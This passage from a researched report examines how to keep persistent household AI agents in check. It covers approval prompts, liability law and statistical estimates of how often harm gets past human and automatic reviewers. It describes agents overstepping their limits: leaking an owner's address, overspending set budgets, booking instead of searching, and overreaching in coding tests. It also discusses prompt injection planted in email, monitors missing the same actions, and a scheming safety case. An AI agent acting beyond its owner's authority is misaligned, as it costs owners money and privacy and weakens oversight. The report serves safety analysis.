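Michael and Roesner note that CaMeL and FIDES fix their security rules in the system's design, which suits an owner who does nothing but not one with unusual needs. A later system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and lets people override the default rules, but it asks them so often that they are burdened again. None of the 21 systems Michael and Roesner surveyed had a mathematical proof that its enforcement software works correctly. *Tether* (2026) has since described a verified engine for enforcing such rules, but even a perfect engine would have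 let Muse send Robb's address if the rules allowed it.

### Which decisions should still reach the owner?

*How to Ask for Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012), which Michael and Roesner cite, treats a smartphone user's attention as a scarce resource to save for decisions with serious consequences. It recommends that the phone allow and record an action if the user can easily undo it or if it is merely annoying. Otherwise, if the user starts the action herself, what she does can serve as the permission. For example, pressing a camera button allows an app to take that photograph. The phone should interrupt her with a question only when neither approach works, and it should ask for lasting permission at installation only as a last resort.

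This scheme fits a persistent agent poorly because the agent acts while its owner is away. Under the original method, much of its work would need permission at installation, when people are least attentive to what they are accepting. It is better for the agent to prepare the serious action and wait for the owner to review it. The table adapts the scheme to household errands.

| Action | Treatment | Why |
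|---|---|---|
| Archiving mail, writing drafts, moving a private calendar entry | Allow and record | She can reverse it in a few clicks |
| Sharing a photo that she has picked for someone | Treat her choice as permission | It shows what she wants and who should get it |
| Buying a cheap item that she can return free | Allow within a fixed limit | The possible loss is small |
| Paying a new recipient or a large sum | Ask | The money may be hard to recover |
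| Revealing her address, or committing her or her family to be somewhere | Ask | It depends on facts that she knows |
| Deleting data permanently or widening the agent's access | Ask on a separate screen | The damage may be lasting, and the agent shouldn't write the question |

The invented owner with the dentist's appointment received three prompts in her day, about a reply to her manager, a refund request and a charger. This scheme would drop the charger prompt and probably the refund prompt. She could press "send" on the reply herself with little interruption. The scheme would also add a prompt before the dentist's appointment was moved, because someone else may take the original slot. That prompt would have spared her son a longer toothache, and she would have two decisions to make instead of three.

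She might still approve it without reading it. The scheme should help a distracted owner by giving her fewer and clearer decisions, but only the fixed limits help an owner who approves everything.

### Owners who want something else

One objection to strict defaults is that owners' needs differ. A freelancer may need an agent that emails strangers all day, while a retired person may never want it to email anyone. A single default will be wrong for at least one of them, and the developer who picks it may be guided by the company's own interests. In Michael and Roesner's survey, only one of the 21 systems protected people against the agent's provider, so with most designs the owner has to trust the company that sets the defaults.

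Strict defaults can also lead people to turn them off or work around them. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox didn't fit the work, often because it blocked something legitimate such as testing a program. Repeated offers to leave the sandbox led people to turn it off entirely. After building about 15 safer replacements for risky phone functions, Meta (2025) similarly observed that some of its own app developers might look for ways around a replacement if it used noticeably more memory or processing power.

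Suppose a strict default prevents 90% of harmful actions while it is on, but annoys 40% of owners into switching it off. Across all owners, it prevents 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, of harmful actions. A milder default that prevents 70%, and that only 5% of owners switch off, prevents 0.7 × 0.95, or about 67%. This calculation assumes that owners who switch the default off face the same danger as those who keep it on. Nobody has published such figures for household agents, but a developer could collect them, and should prefer the milder default if the results were similar.

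How much a safeguard reduces the agent's usefulness therefore affects safety too. Safeguards are least likely to annoy people who never notice them, as with hidden passwords, one-time cards and automatic backups. Meta (2026) says it aims to make the secure path the easiest one for app developers, and the same approach suits owners. Restrictions that people do notice should allow narrow exceptions. For example, an owner whose agent can't reach one website should be able to allow that site for a week without removing the whole restriction.

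Tinkerers have a stronger claim to full control. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a spare computer with made-up data endangers very little, and may be trying to learn what the agent does without limits. Developers have no good reason to prevent this, and they couldn't if the software is open source. They can still make the unsafe option hard to choose by accident, as OpenClaw does with its command to "dangerously force" an installation. The do-nothing test applies only to people who never choose that option.

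The claim is weaker when other people bear the consequences. Robb accepted some risk by experimenting with Muse, but the buyer who travelled to Robb's building with his wife and daughter had not, and he believed he was writing to Robb. A tinkerer can reasonably waive protections for her own files, but not for the people her agent contacts or for other customers whose data the same company holds.

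## Who answers for harm the owner did not prevent?

The law rarely requires developers to make the owner's approval an effective safeguard. Her approval matters more in deciding who bears the loss after an agent causes harm, because it can be evidence that she agreed to a purchase or was partly to blame for the damage.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it covers few household agents. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. The provider must also help her stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

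The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the person or organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the resulting split of responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the AI Act usually requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

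High-risk systems are mainly those used in areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit and policing, and those in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Sorting a household's mail or buying a charger is in neither group. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The EU originally planned to start with Annex III systems in August 2026.

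The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of a deployer. An owner who never checks what her agent does with her private mail therefore doesn't breach any oversight duty. The exemption is sensible, since few households could meet such duties, but it doesn't transfer the duties to the developer. For an ordinary household agent, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to make sure that the approval prompts work.

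### Which losses the new EU liability rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers, careless or not, pay for certain kinds of damage from defective products. It counts software as a product. According to the Directive's introductory text, reproduced by Lexaris, this includes software used through the cloud, and companies providing AI systems count as manufacturers. An agent that is free to use can also be covered if the company supplies it commercially. According to IAPP (2024), a professional association for privacy specialists, supplying software in exchange for personal data counts as commercial in certain cases.

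The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected from 9 December. OpenAI opened Dots to the European Economic Area on 2 December and Meta opened Muse to the EU on 7 December, just before the cut-off. The timing may be a coincidence, but it could matter to their first European owners. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), products already on the market stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. Developers update agents constantly, so both products may soon come under the Directive, though a court might have to decide which update was substantial enough.

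The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. OpenClaw probably qualifies, since a foundation runs the project and gives the program away. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw could still be liable for defects in that product.

The Directive also covers only certain types of damage. The table lists harms an agent could cause and whether the Directive covers each one, assuming the owner can show the agent was defective.

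| What the agent does | Does the Directive cover the damage? |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photographs or private mail | Yes, as destruction of data not used for professional purposes |
| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the data are professional |
| Buys something the owner didn't want | Probably not, because the list doesn't include purely financial loss |
| Reveals her address to a stranger | Not by itself, but injury or medically recognised psychological harm that resulted would count |

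Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, taking into account how people can reasonably be expected to use it. An owner could argue that developers should expect owners to approve prompts out of habit, since Anthropic itself has published evidence that this happens. The developer could reply that she was at fault for not reading the prompt. If a court agrees, it may reduce or refuse her compensation. The Directive doesn't specify whether approving a clear prompt without reading it counts as fault, so national courts will have to decide.

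A stranger's part in the damage doesn't reduce the developer's liability in this way. If text planted in an email causes a defective agent to delete the owner's photographs, the developer can't pay her less by blaming whoever wrote the email.

The owner has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when the developer holds most of the records. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer does not. The court also presumes a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she has shown that a defect is likely. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

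She has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. That starting point is useful because agents' failures can take a long time to discover. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) cites a public record of 59 incidents kept by the security firm Manifold. Half of the incidents went undiscovered for 70 days or more, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59.

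### When an agent's purchase binds its owner in the United States

In the US, an owner will usually have to honour a purchase that her agent makes. The main law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It allows automated systems to make a contract with each other even if no person reviewed the deal. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that shopping agents can probably commit their users to such contracts.

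Section 10 of the Act lets people cancel the effect of some mistakes. Arizona's version, in the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, applies when someone makes an error while dealing with another person's automated system and the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. For example, a shopper might type 11 instead of 1 on a website that accepts orders without a confirmation page. To cancel, she must report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right through its terms.

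The rule's text covers a person's own error in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". The Future of Privacy Forum reads it more broadly, as a way out of purchases by an agent whose user had no opportunity to correct an error. Under the text, if an owner asks for one charger and her own agent orders 11, the error is the agent's, and the agent was acting for her. The ordinary law of mistake and the terms of the purchase would probably decide whether she has to pay.

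Even on the broader reading, an approval prompt could defeat her claim, because it gave her a chance to correct the error. The Forum lists confirmation prompts among the ways companies reduce the risk that users will cancel purchases, and adds that activity logs can help a company show that the user authorised a purchase. The test is whether she had an opportunity to catch the mistake, regardless of how many people catch mistakes when given one, so a prompt that most people approve without reading could still protect the companies involved.

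### Warnings and safer designs

American product-liability law gives less protection to companies that rely on the user's attention. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary that courts often follow, states that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. For example, a company that could fit a cheap guard to a saw can't just print a warning on the handle instead.

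An approval prompt resembles a warning because it tells the owner about an action and leaves her to prevent the harm. By the same reasoning, a developer that could easily keep home addresses out of automatic replies shouldn't escape liability just because it displayed a prompt.

It is uncertain whether courts would apply this principle to an agent. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, argues in a model bill for US states that courts have applied product-liability law inconsistently to software and AI. Product-liability claims also generally require injury or damage to property, so an owner who lost only money would usually need a different kind of claim.

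Several proposals would make developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act would apply product-liability law to AI systems, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary lists defective design and failure to warn as separate grounds for a claim. A developer that had warned its users could therefore still be sued over its design. According to a Future of Life Institute summary, the model bill would have courts consider an AI system's human control mechanisms when deciding whether it was defective. An approval step that most people click through might then count against the developer.

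Other proposals focus on third parties, who are neither the owner nor the developer. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline of the planned bill on 19 November 2026 and were still seeking comments on its text. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include incident reporting, civil penalties and safety requirements for the most advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As described, this liability would help the buyer who travelled to Matt Robb's building more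 than Robb himself.

Vogel explains that companies in California can't avoid civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The law covers people who use AI as well as those who develop it, so an owner sued over what her agent did couldn't use this defence either.

### What terms of service leave the owner

Developers' terms usually put most of the loss on the owner. OpenClaw is released under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that provides software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability for damage. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024 limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's consumer terms of 2025 had a similar limit but counted only six months of payments.

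Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could therefore have recovered at most $240 from OpenAI, $120 from Anthropic and nothing from OpenClaw's developers. Someone using a free plan could have recovered up to $100 from either company. In both cases, the customer would have needed a valid claim to recover anything. Both companies' terms predate their persistent agents, Dots and Duet, and either company may have revised its terms since.

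The law can override such terms. The Product Liability Directive doesn't let manufacturers limit by contract what they owe an injured person. In the US, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on the user because it is unconscionable, or roughly, grossly unfair. But few owners will pay a lawyer to test this over a $100 purchase.

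### An unwanted purchase, approved by habit

Suppose an owner asks her agent to buy a phone charger, and it picks a $180 charger for an electric bicycle. The approval prompt shows the product's name and price. She approves the purchase between meetings, as she has approved dozens of harmless requests, and discovers the mistake when the parcel arrives.

In the EU, her best remedy is the general consumer right to withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The shop has to refund the price, though she may have to pay the return postage. She can withdraw even if she approved the purchase, whatever her reason for approving it.

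If she opens the parcel after three weeks, her position is weaker. The Product Liability Directive probably won't help, because she has lost only money. She could claim under national contract law that the agent's service was faulty, but the developer would answer that she had approved this exact charger and price.

In the US, no general federal rule lets her return an online purchase because she changed her mind, so she depends on the shop's policy or any protection the payment service offers. Section 10 is unlikely to help, since the agent was her own and the prompt gave her a chance to stop the purchase. A product-liability claim would probably fail because nothing was damaged. If neither the shop nor the payment service refunds her, she will probably have to cover the $180 herself.

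The prompt did little to protect the owner of the bicycle charger, and she might have a better case if the agent had never asked her. Vogel cites a report about the investor Jason Yeh, who asked the agent Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table instead, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. The restaurant had received what looked like an ordinary booking in his name, so it had some reason to charge him. But if Yeh complained to Instinct's developer, the company couldn't say that he had approved the booking.

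### Britain's ban on shared default passwords

Lawmakers have moved a security duty from users to manufacturers before. For years, manufacturers sold cameras and routers with the same factory password on every unit and advised buyers to change it, but many didn't. In 2016 the Mirai malware tried a short list of factory logins and took over hundreds of thousands of devices, which attackers used to knock websites offline.

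Since 29 April 2024, UK law has required connected consumer devices to have either a password unique to each unit or one that the user sets. Manufacturers, importers and distributors are responsible for complying, and face fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A buyer who never opens the settings still gets a device without a shared password.

OpenClaw had a very similar problem with the example login token in a published set-up guide. It now rejects such tokens, although the UK rules don't cover programs that people install on their own computers.

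The precedent works less well for approval prompts. Hardly anyone wants a password that thousands of strangers also have, so users lose almost nothing when such passwords are banned. But many owners want an agent to buy things and send messages, so forbidding this would remove much of its use to them. The ban is a good model for hidden credentials and safe network defaults, but it helps little in deciding whether an agent should buy a particular charger.

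### Should the owner or the developer bear the loss?

The case for making owners bear the loss starts from their choice to use an agent and give it access. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech, quoted by Sataua, compares using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list", with the risk depending on which keys a person hands over. Rivera was describing the risk rather than arguing about liability, but her comparison fits this argument. The owner also benefits from the agent's work and knows best what she wants. If developers had to refund every purchase an owner regretted, she would have less reason to read the prompts, and careful users would help pay for careless ones through higher prices.

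Some in the industry also think existing law is largely adequate. *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) quotes Jodie Kelley, head of the Electronic Transactions Association, who told Congress in January that many existing principles, including authorisation, consent and liability, apply to agents. They do apply, but they give the owner's consent a lot of weight, and the evidence on approval prompts suggests that she often consents out of habit.

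The Future of Life Institute argues, against the developer's position, that developers are best placed to make their models safe because they alone control the models' design, training data, test results and control mechanisms.

Suppose a design flaw costs one owner in 1,000 a loss of $50 each month. The average loss is five cents per owner a month, so no owner has much reason to spend an evening guarding against it. With a million owners, the losses total $50,000 a month. If the developer had to cover them, a $200,000 repair would pay for itself in four months. If the owners bear the losses, the developer has much less financial reason to make the repair, though it may still want to protect its reputation.

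Liability can also reduce safety. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, favours letting some claims reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect. But Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. For example, Anthropic published its finding that most testers approved a dangerous command, but a company that expected lawyers to quote such a result in court might not run the test.

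Vogel wants companies to decide who is responsible for what before they release an agent, including who investigates an unauthorised action, who can stop it and how the user gets her money back. An owner could then recover $200 without suing. The companies would still need to define "unauthorised", which Robb and Meta disagreed about.

The better arguments favour dividing losses according to what could have prevented them. Developers should pay when a limit that almost every owner would want could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. It is fairer for the owner to bear the loss when the decision depended on her own preferences and the permission prompt stated the consequences clearly. By this standard, Meta would have to answer for Muse offering Robb's item below his minimum price. It would probably also have to answer for Muse sharing the address, because the permission prompt didn't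 make clear that replies could include it.

The bicycle charger is a harder case, because the prompt was accurate but the owner had stopped reading. A court could ask the developer how often ordinary users catch a mistake planted in the same prompt after they have seen dozens of harmless prompts. If nearly all miss it, the owner's approval is weak evidence that she agreed to the purchase.

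## How much assurance do the layers add up to?

Assurance is a justified upper limit on how often and how badly things go wrong. An owner would have it if, for example, good evidence showed that her agent would make at most one unwanted purchase a year, costing at most $100. Feeling in control is not enough, because *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found that people felt in control even when they blocked the least overreach.

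Most agents come with several safeguards, so the owner needs to know how much harm gets past all of them. The average number of harmful actions that take effect in a year is

N × h × m

where N is the number of consequential actions (those that send, buy, delete or change something), h is the share of them that would do harm if nothing stopped them, and m is the share of those that the safeguards miss.

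### A worked year

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions | 50 a day, or 18,250 a year | Invented, and high for most households |
| Share that would be harmful | 1 in 1,000 | Invented |
| Person's catch rate | 13.6% | Anthropic's testers, on plainly dangerous commands |
| Automatic reviewer's catch rate | 89% | The same commands |
| What happens after a block | The agent gives up | A simplification, since agents often try another way |

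The agent attempts about 18 harmful actions in the year. About 16 get past a person who approves or denies each one, and about two get past the automatic reviewer. The next table shows how these numbers change if the harm rate is ten times higher or ten times lower.

| Share that would be harmful | Harmful attempts a year | Past a person | Past the automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
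| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 183 | 158 | 20 |

The agent's error rate matters as much as the choice of reviewer. An owner whose agent errs once in 100 actions suffers more harm, even with an automatic reviewer, than an owner who relies on her own approvals but whose agent errs once in 1,000.

These figures are averages, and some owners will do much worse. If harmful actions occur independently, an average of two a year means about 14% of owners have none and about 5% have five or more.

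The catch rates may not hold for a household either. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. At that rate, about three harmful actions a year would get through instead of two. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%, which would mean roughly two to five a year. The owner could also catch more than 13.6%. The non-experts who judged every action in the permission experiment caught 59.6%, and if she did as well, about seven would get past her instead of 16.

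Two owners of the same agent could report very different harm rates if they disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 difficult programming actions as each one. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of them safe, while the cautious one labeled only 45 safe.

### How often do consumer agents overreach?

Nobody has published the harm rate for a personal agent's everyday actions. The closest measurement comes from Wajo, a company that tested its own assistant, Fo. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used a simulated world of businesses and people with their own inboxes, websites and phone lines. A simulated user answered the agent's questions.

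Sixty of the tasks contained a trap, and each agent tried every task three times. In one kind of trap, the user asks the agent to "see what Dana thinks" about a draft that the user hasn't approved for sending. The agent should ask before sending it, and the user then says no. In a matched version the user says yes, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything.

| System | Trap runs with a violation | Rate |
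|---|---|---|
| Fo | 10 of 172 | 6% |
| Fo without its guardrails | 20 of 173 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with basic instructions | 43 of 174 | 25% |
| OpenClaw | 46 of 174 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with basic instructions | 48 of 169 | 28% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash with basic instructions | 72 of 175 | 41% |

Fo's guardrails worked mostly by lowering m. With them on, the assistant still decided to send much the same unrequested emails, but the guardrail held each message until the user answered. The drawbacks were more questions and slightly more caution. Fo passed 91% of the matched versions, compared with 94% to 95% for the three models with basic instructions.

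Wajo wrote both the test and the winning assistant, so an outside group should repeat the comparison. The rates apply only to traps, and Olieslagers and colleagues didn't measure how often real users' errands contain one. If one consequential action in 100 resembled a trap, the year in the worked example would include about 11 violations with Fo and 48 with OpenClaw. The example's 18 harmful attempts fall between those numbers, but the rate of one in 100 is a guess.

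Coding agents show a similar spread. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four products with harmless requests in 500 scenarios designed to tempt them into doing too much. They overreached in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product, so an owner can infer little about her risk from the model's name.

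The wording of the request also affected the results. In the paired scenarios, Claude Code never overreached when the request stated what it was allowed to do, but it overreached 17.1% of the time without that statement. Qu and colleagues suspect that the agent was responding to the statement's wording rather than working out the limits for itself. Few owners write such a statement for every errand, so tests that include one will probably make agents look safer than they are in everyday use.

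Collections of incidents can't supply the missing rate. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 261 of 695 cases as boundary violations. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 7.5% of the reports involve an agent going beyond its task and 4.2% involve one that should have asked first. Both papers show which failures people report, but not how many actions went well.

### Why two checks catch less than multiplication promises

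An owner might combine the automatic reviewer with her own approval. In the tester study, the reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands and people missed 86.4%. If those misses were independent, about 9.5% of the dangerous commands, or 100 of the 1,053, would have got past both.

Anthropic's reviewer caught 937 commands and the testers caught six that it had missed, for a total of 943, or 89.6%. The other 110 got past both. Multiplying the miss rates would have predicted about 16 extra catches instead of six. In the worked example, adding the person reduces the year's harmful actions from 2.0 to 1.9.

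Multiplying the checks' miss rates works only if the checks fail independently, meaning a person is as likely to catch a command the reviewer missed as any other command. But a command that looks harmless to the reviewer often looks harmless to a person too. Chance alone would produce a shortfall this large in fewer than 1 in 100 such studies.

This problem long predates AI agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a task.

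Two AI reviewers can miss the same harmful actions. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of fixed rules and several AI models on 560 actions that ought to be blocked. Two of the models each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2%. The fixed rules missed 13.4%, more than either model, yet the rules and one model both missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent.

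Yang expresses the result as the number of independent layers that a combination is worth:

n = ln P / ln g

Here P is the share of dangerous actions that every check misses, and g is the geometric mean of the checks' individual miss rates. For the two models, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, and for the rules and one model it is about 2.1. Adding a second AI reviewer therefore helped much less than adding the rules, which are a weaker check but of a different kind.

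Improving one layer may not help the layers catch more together. Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud services, which cut its miss rate by a fifth. But the rule layer combined with any three of the AI models caught no more than before, because those three models together had already caught everything the extra rules newly caught.

These results come from written examples, with no attacker adapting to the checks. The rules alone missed 52.9% of the examples from outside the rule project, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

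The percentages also include referrals to a person as catches. Yang found that counting referrals as misses reversed five conclusions. The stricter count is safer for an owner, because the non-experts in the permission experiment approved nearly half of the overreach that an automatic reviewer referred to them.

### What a test with no failures can show

An agent that passes every test may still fail later. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians take 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients.

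In tests of Claude Code's auto mode, none of the 720 prompt injection attempts on each model succeeded. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/720, or about 0.4%, on the success rate.

But those attempts came from only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. Repeating a scenario shows whether the agent handles that attack consistently, but adds little evidence about different attacks. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit is 3/72, or about 4%. An owner whose agent met 100 new attacks in a year could then expect at most about four to succeed, provided the attacks resembled those in the test. An attacker who studies the reviewer would choose different attacks, so the limit would not apply to them.

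Smaller tests justify even less. In Wajo's trust tasks, Fo never followed a planted instruction, but it had only six chances. Olieslagers and colleagues report an exact upper limit of 39%. Readers can't calculate a limit when a company publishes "0%" without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that the company may have rounded the figure, so it may not even mean zero failures.

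Suppose an owner's agent takes 18,250 consequential actions a year. To show that at most one a year would be harmful on average, a developer would need about 54,750 independent trials without a failure. To show that at most one in ten years would be harmful, it would need about 547,500. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) similarly concludes that a practical number of tests on an AI model can rule out common harms but not sufficiently rare ones, even if none of the tests fails.

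Limits for separate harms are also hard to combine. A 95% limit for spending and another for privacy don't give 95% confidence that both hold. To have 95% confidence that limits for five kinds of harm all hold, a developer would have to raise each limit by about half, according to Olieslagers and colleagues. By contrast, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying or adding upper limits compounds their pessimism. A developer would do better to test all the safeguards together and count what gets through.

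### An owner's quiet month

An owner can apply the rule of three to her own experience. After a month of 1,500 consequential actions with no harm, her upper limit on the rate of harmful actions is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. If the agent keeps acting at the same pace, that limit allows up to 36 harmful actions a year.

The quiet month is some evidence of safety, because an agent that did harm once in 100 actions would almost never get through 1,500 without an incident. But the month hardly distinguishes an agent that does harm once in 1,000 actions from one that does harm half as often. By Kaur's method, it only halves the odds that she has the worse one. Even in the worked example, where 16 harmful actions get past a person in a year, about 27% of months would have none.

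She also counts only the harm she notices. If she notices half of it, the same month is consistent with up to 73 harmful actions a year. Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug seems to have no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked and for how long. Many agent incidents take months to discover, so some of the past month's problems could still be hidden.

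Her 1,500 actions may not be independent either. An agent that does the same 50 things every day for a month has shown only that it can do those 50 things. For a new kind of errand, the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 3/50, or 6%. Summer Yue's weeks of success with a test inbox had the same weakness.

### No published safety case

A developer is much better placed than an owner to gather this evidence, because it can run large tests and compare many users' experience. It could present the result as a safety case, also called an assurance case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a bounded claim about a system, with the arguments, assumptions and evidence that support it. The claim has to specify the version, tasks, tools and acceptable risk. Changing any of these may require new evidence, which is demanding when companies constantly update their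 products.

No developer appears to have published a safety case for a personal agent. Sheasha's account of Muse is the nearest equivalent from a large company. It explains how the defences work, which a safety case would need, but doesn't establish how often they fail.

Google DeepMind has published a safety case on a different question, arguing that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to secretly pursue goals of their own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the case relied on human oversight without specifying what the overseers would do. It points out that AI systems can produce more than people can realistically review, and that reviewers tire and defer to machines. A safety case for a household agent would face the same objection if it relied on the owner's approvals.

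A developer could instead argue that a system is safe because its design limits what it can do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes claims of this kind. Such claims need much less evidence about how the model or the owner will behave.

### Limiting the size of a loss

Containment can change the yearly sum even when the number of harmful actions stays the same. If L is the average cost of a harmful action, the expected yearly loss is

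N × h × m × L

A better reviewer lowers m, while a spending limit restricts L. Suppose the two harmful actions that get past the reviewer each year are purchases costing $300 on average. The owner would lose $600 in a typical year, but a single $5,000 purchase could push the loss far above that.

With an enforced limit of $100 a week, she can lose at most $5,200 in a year. This is far more than the average of $600, but it holds even if every purchase is a mistake and the reviewer misses them all, so she doesn't need to know h or m.

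The spending limit has to cover the total, including fees, because two purchases can each stay below the limit but exceed it together. An instruction to the agent isn't enough. In Wajo's trust tasks, OpenClaw, the three models with basic instructions, and Fo without its guardrails each overspent in three of nine runs, even though the user had set a limit. Fo with its guardrails didn't overspend, but nine runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 28%.

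### Which tasks can have a justified limit?

The amount of assurance an owner can get depends mainly on whether something other than her attention limits the damage.

| Task | What can justify a limit | What remains uncertain | Achievable assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and drafting | A login that can't send, buy or delete | Leaks of what the agent reads, errors in its summaries | High against direct damage, lower against leaks |
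| Reversible actions | Backups the agent can't reach, free returns within a spending limit | Errors she notices too late | Moderate, with perhaps many errors but small ones |
| Irreversible actions | Estimates of h and m, unless a fixed limit caps the loss | Rare errors, new attacks and actions that look sensible | Low without a cap |

Irreversible actions may be a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. A model classified the calls, and almost half of them came from software engineering. A household agent that sends messages all day would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions.

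If five of the owner's 50 daily actions were irreversible, the example year would include about 1.8 harmful attempts at irreversible actions. The automatic reviewer would let through 0.2 a year, or one every five years. This estimate doesn't provide assurance, because the harm rate is invented and the catch rate is for plainly dangerous commands.

A cap can move an irreversible action up a grade. The owner may never recover a payment to a stranger, but a weekly limit of $100 keeps the loss small. She can't similarly cap the harm once her agent has sent somebody her home address.
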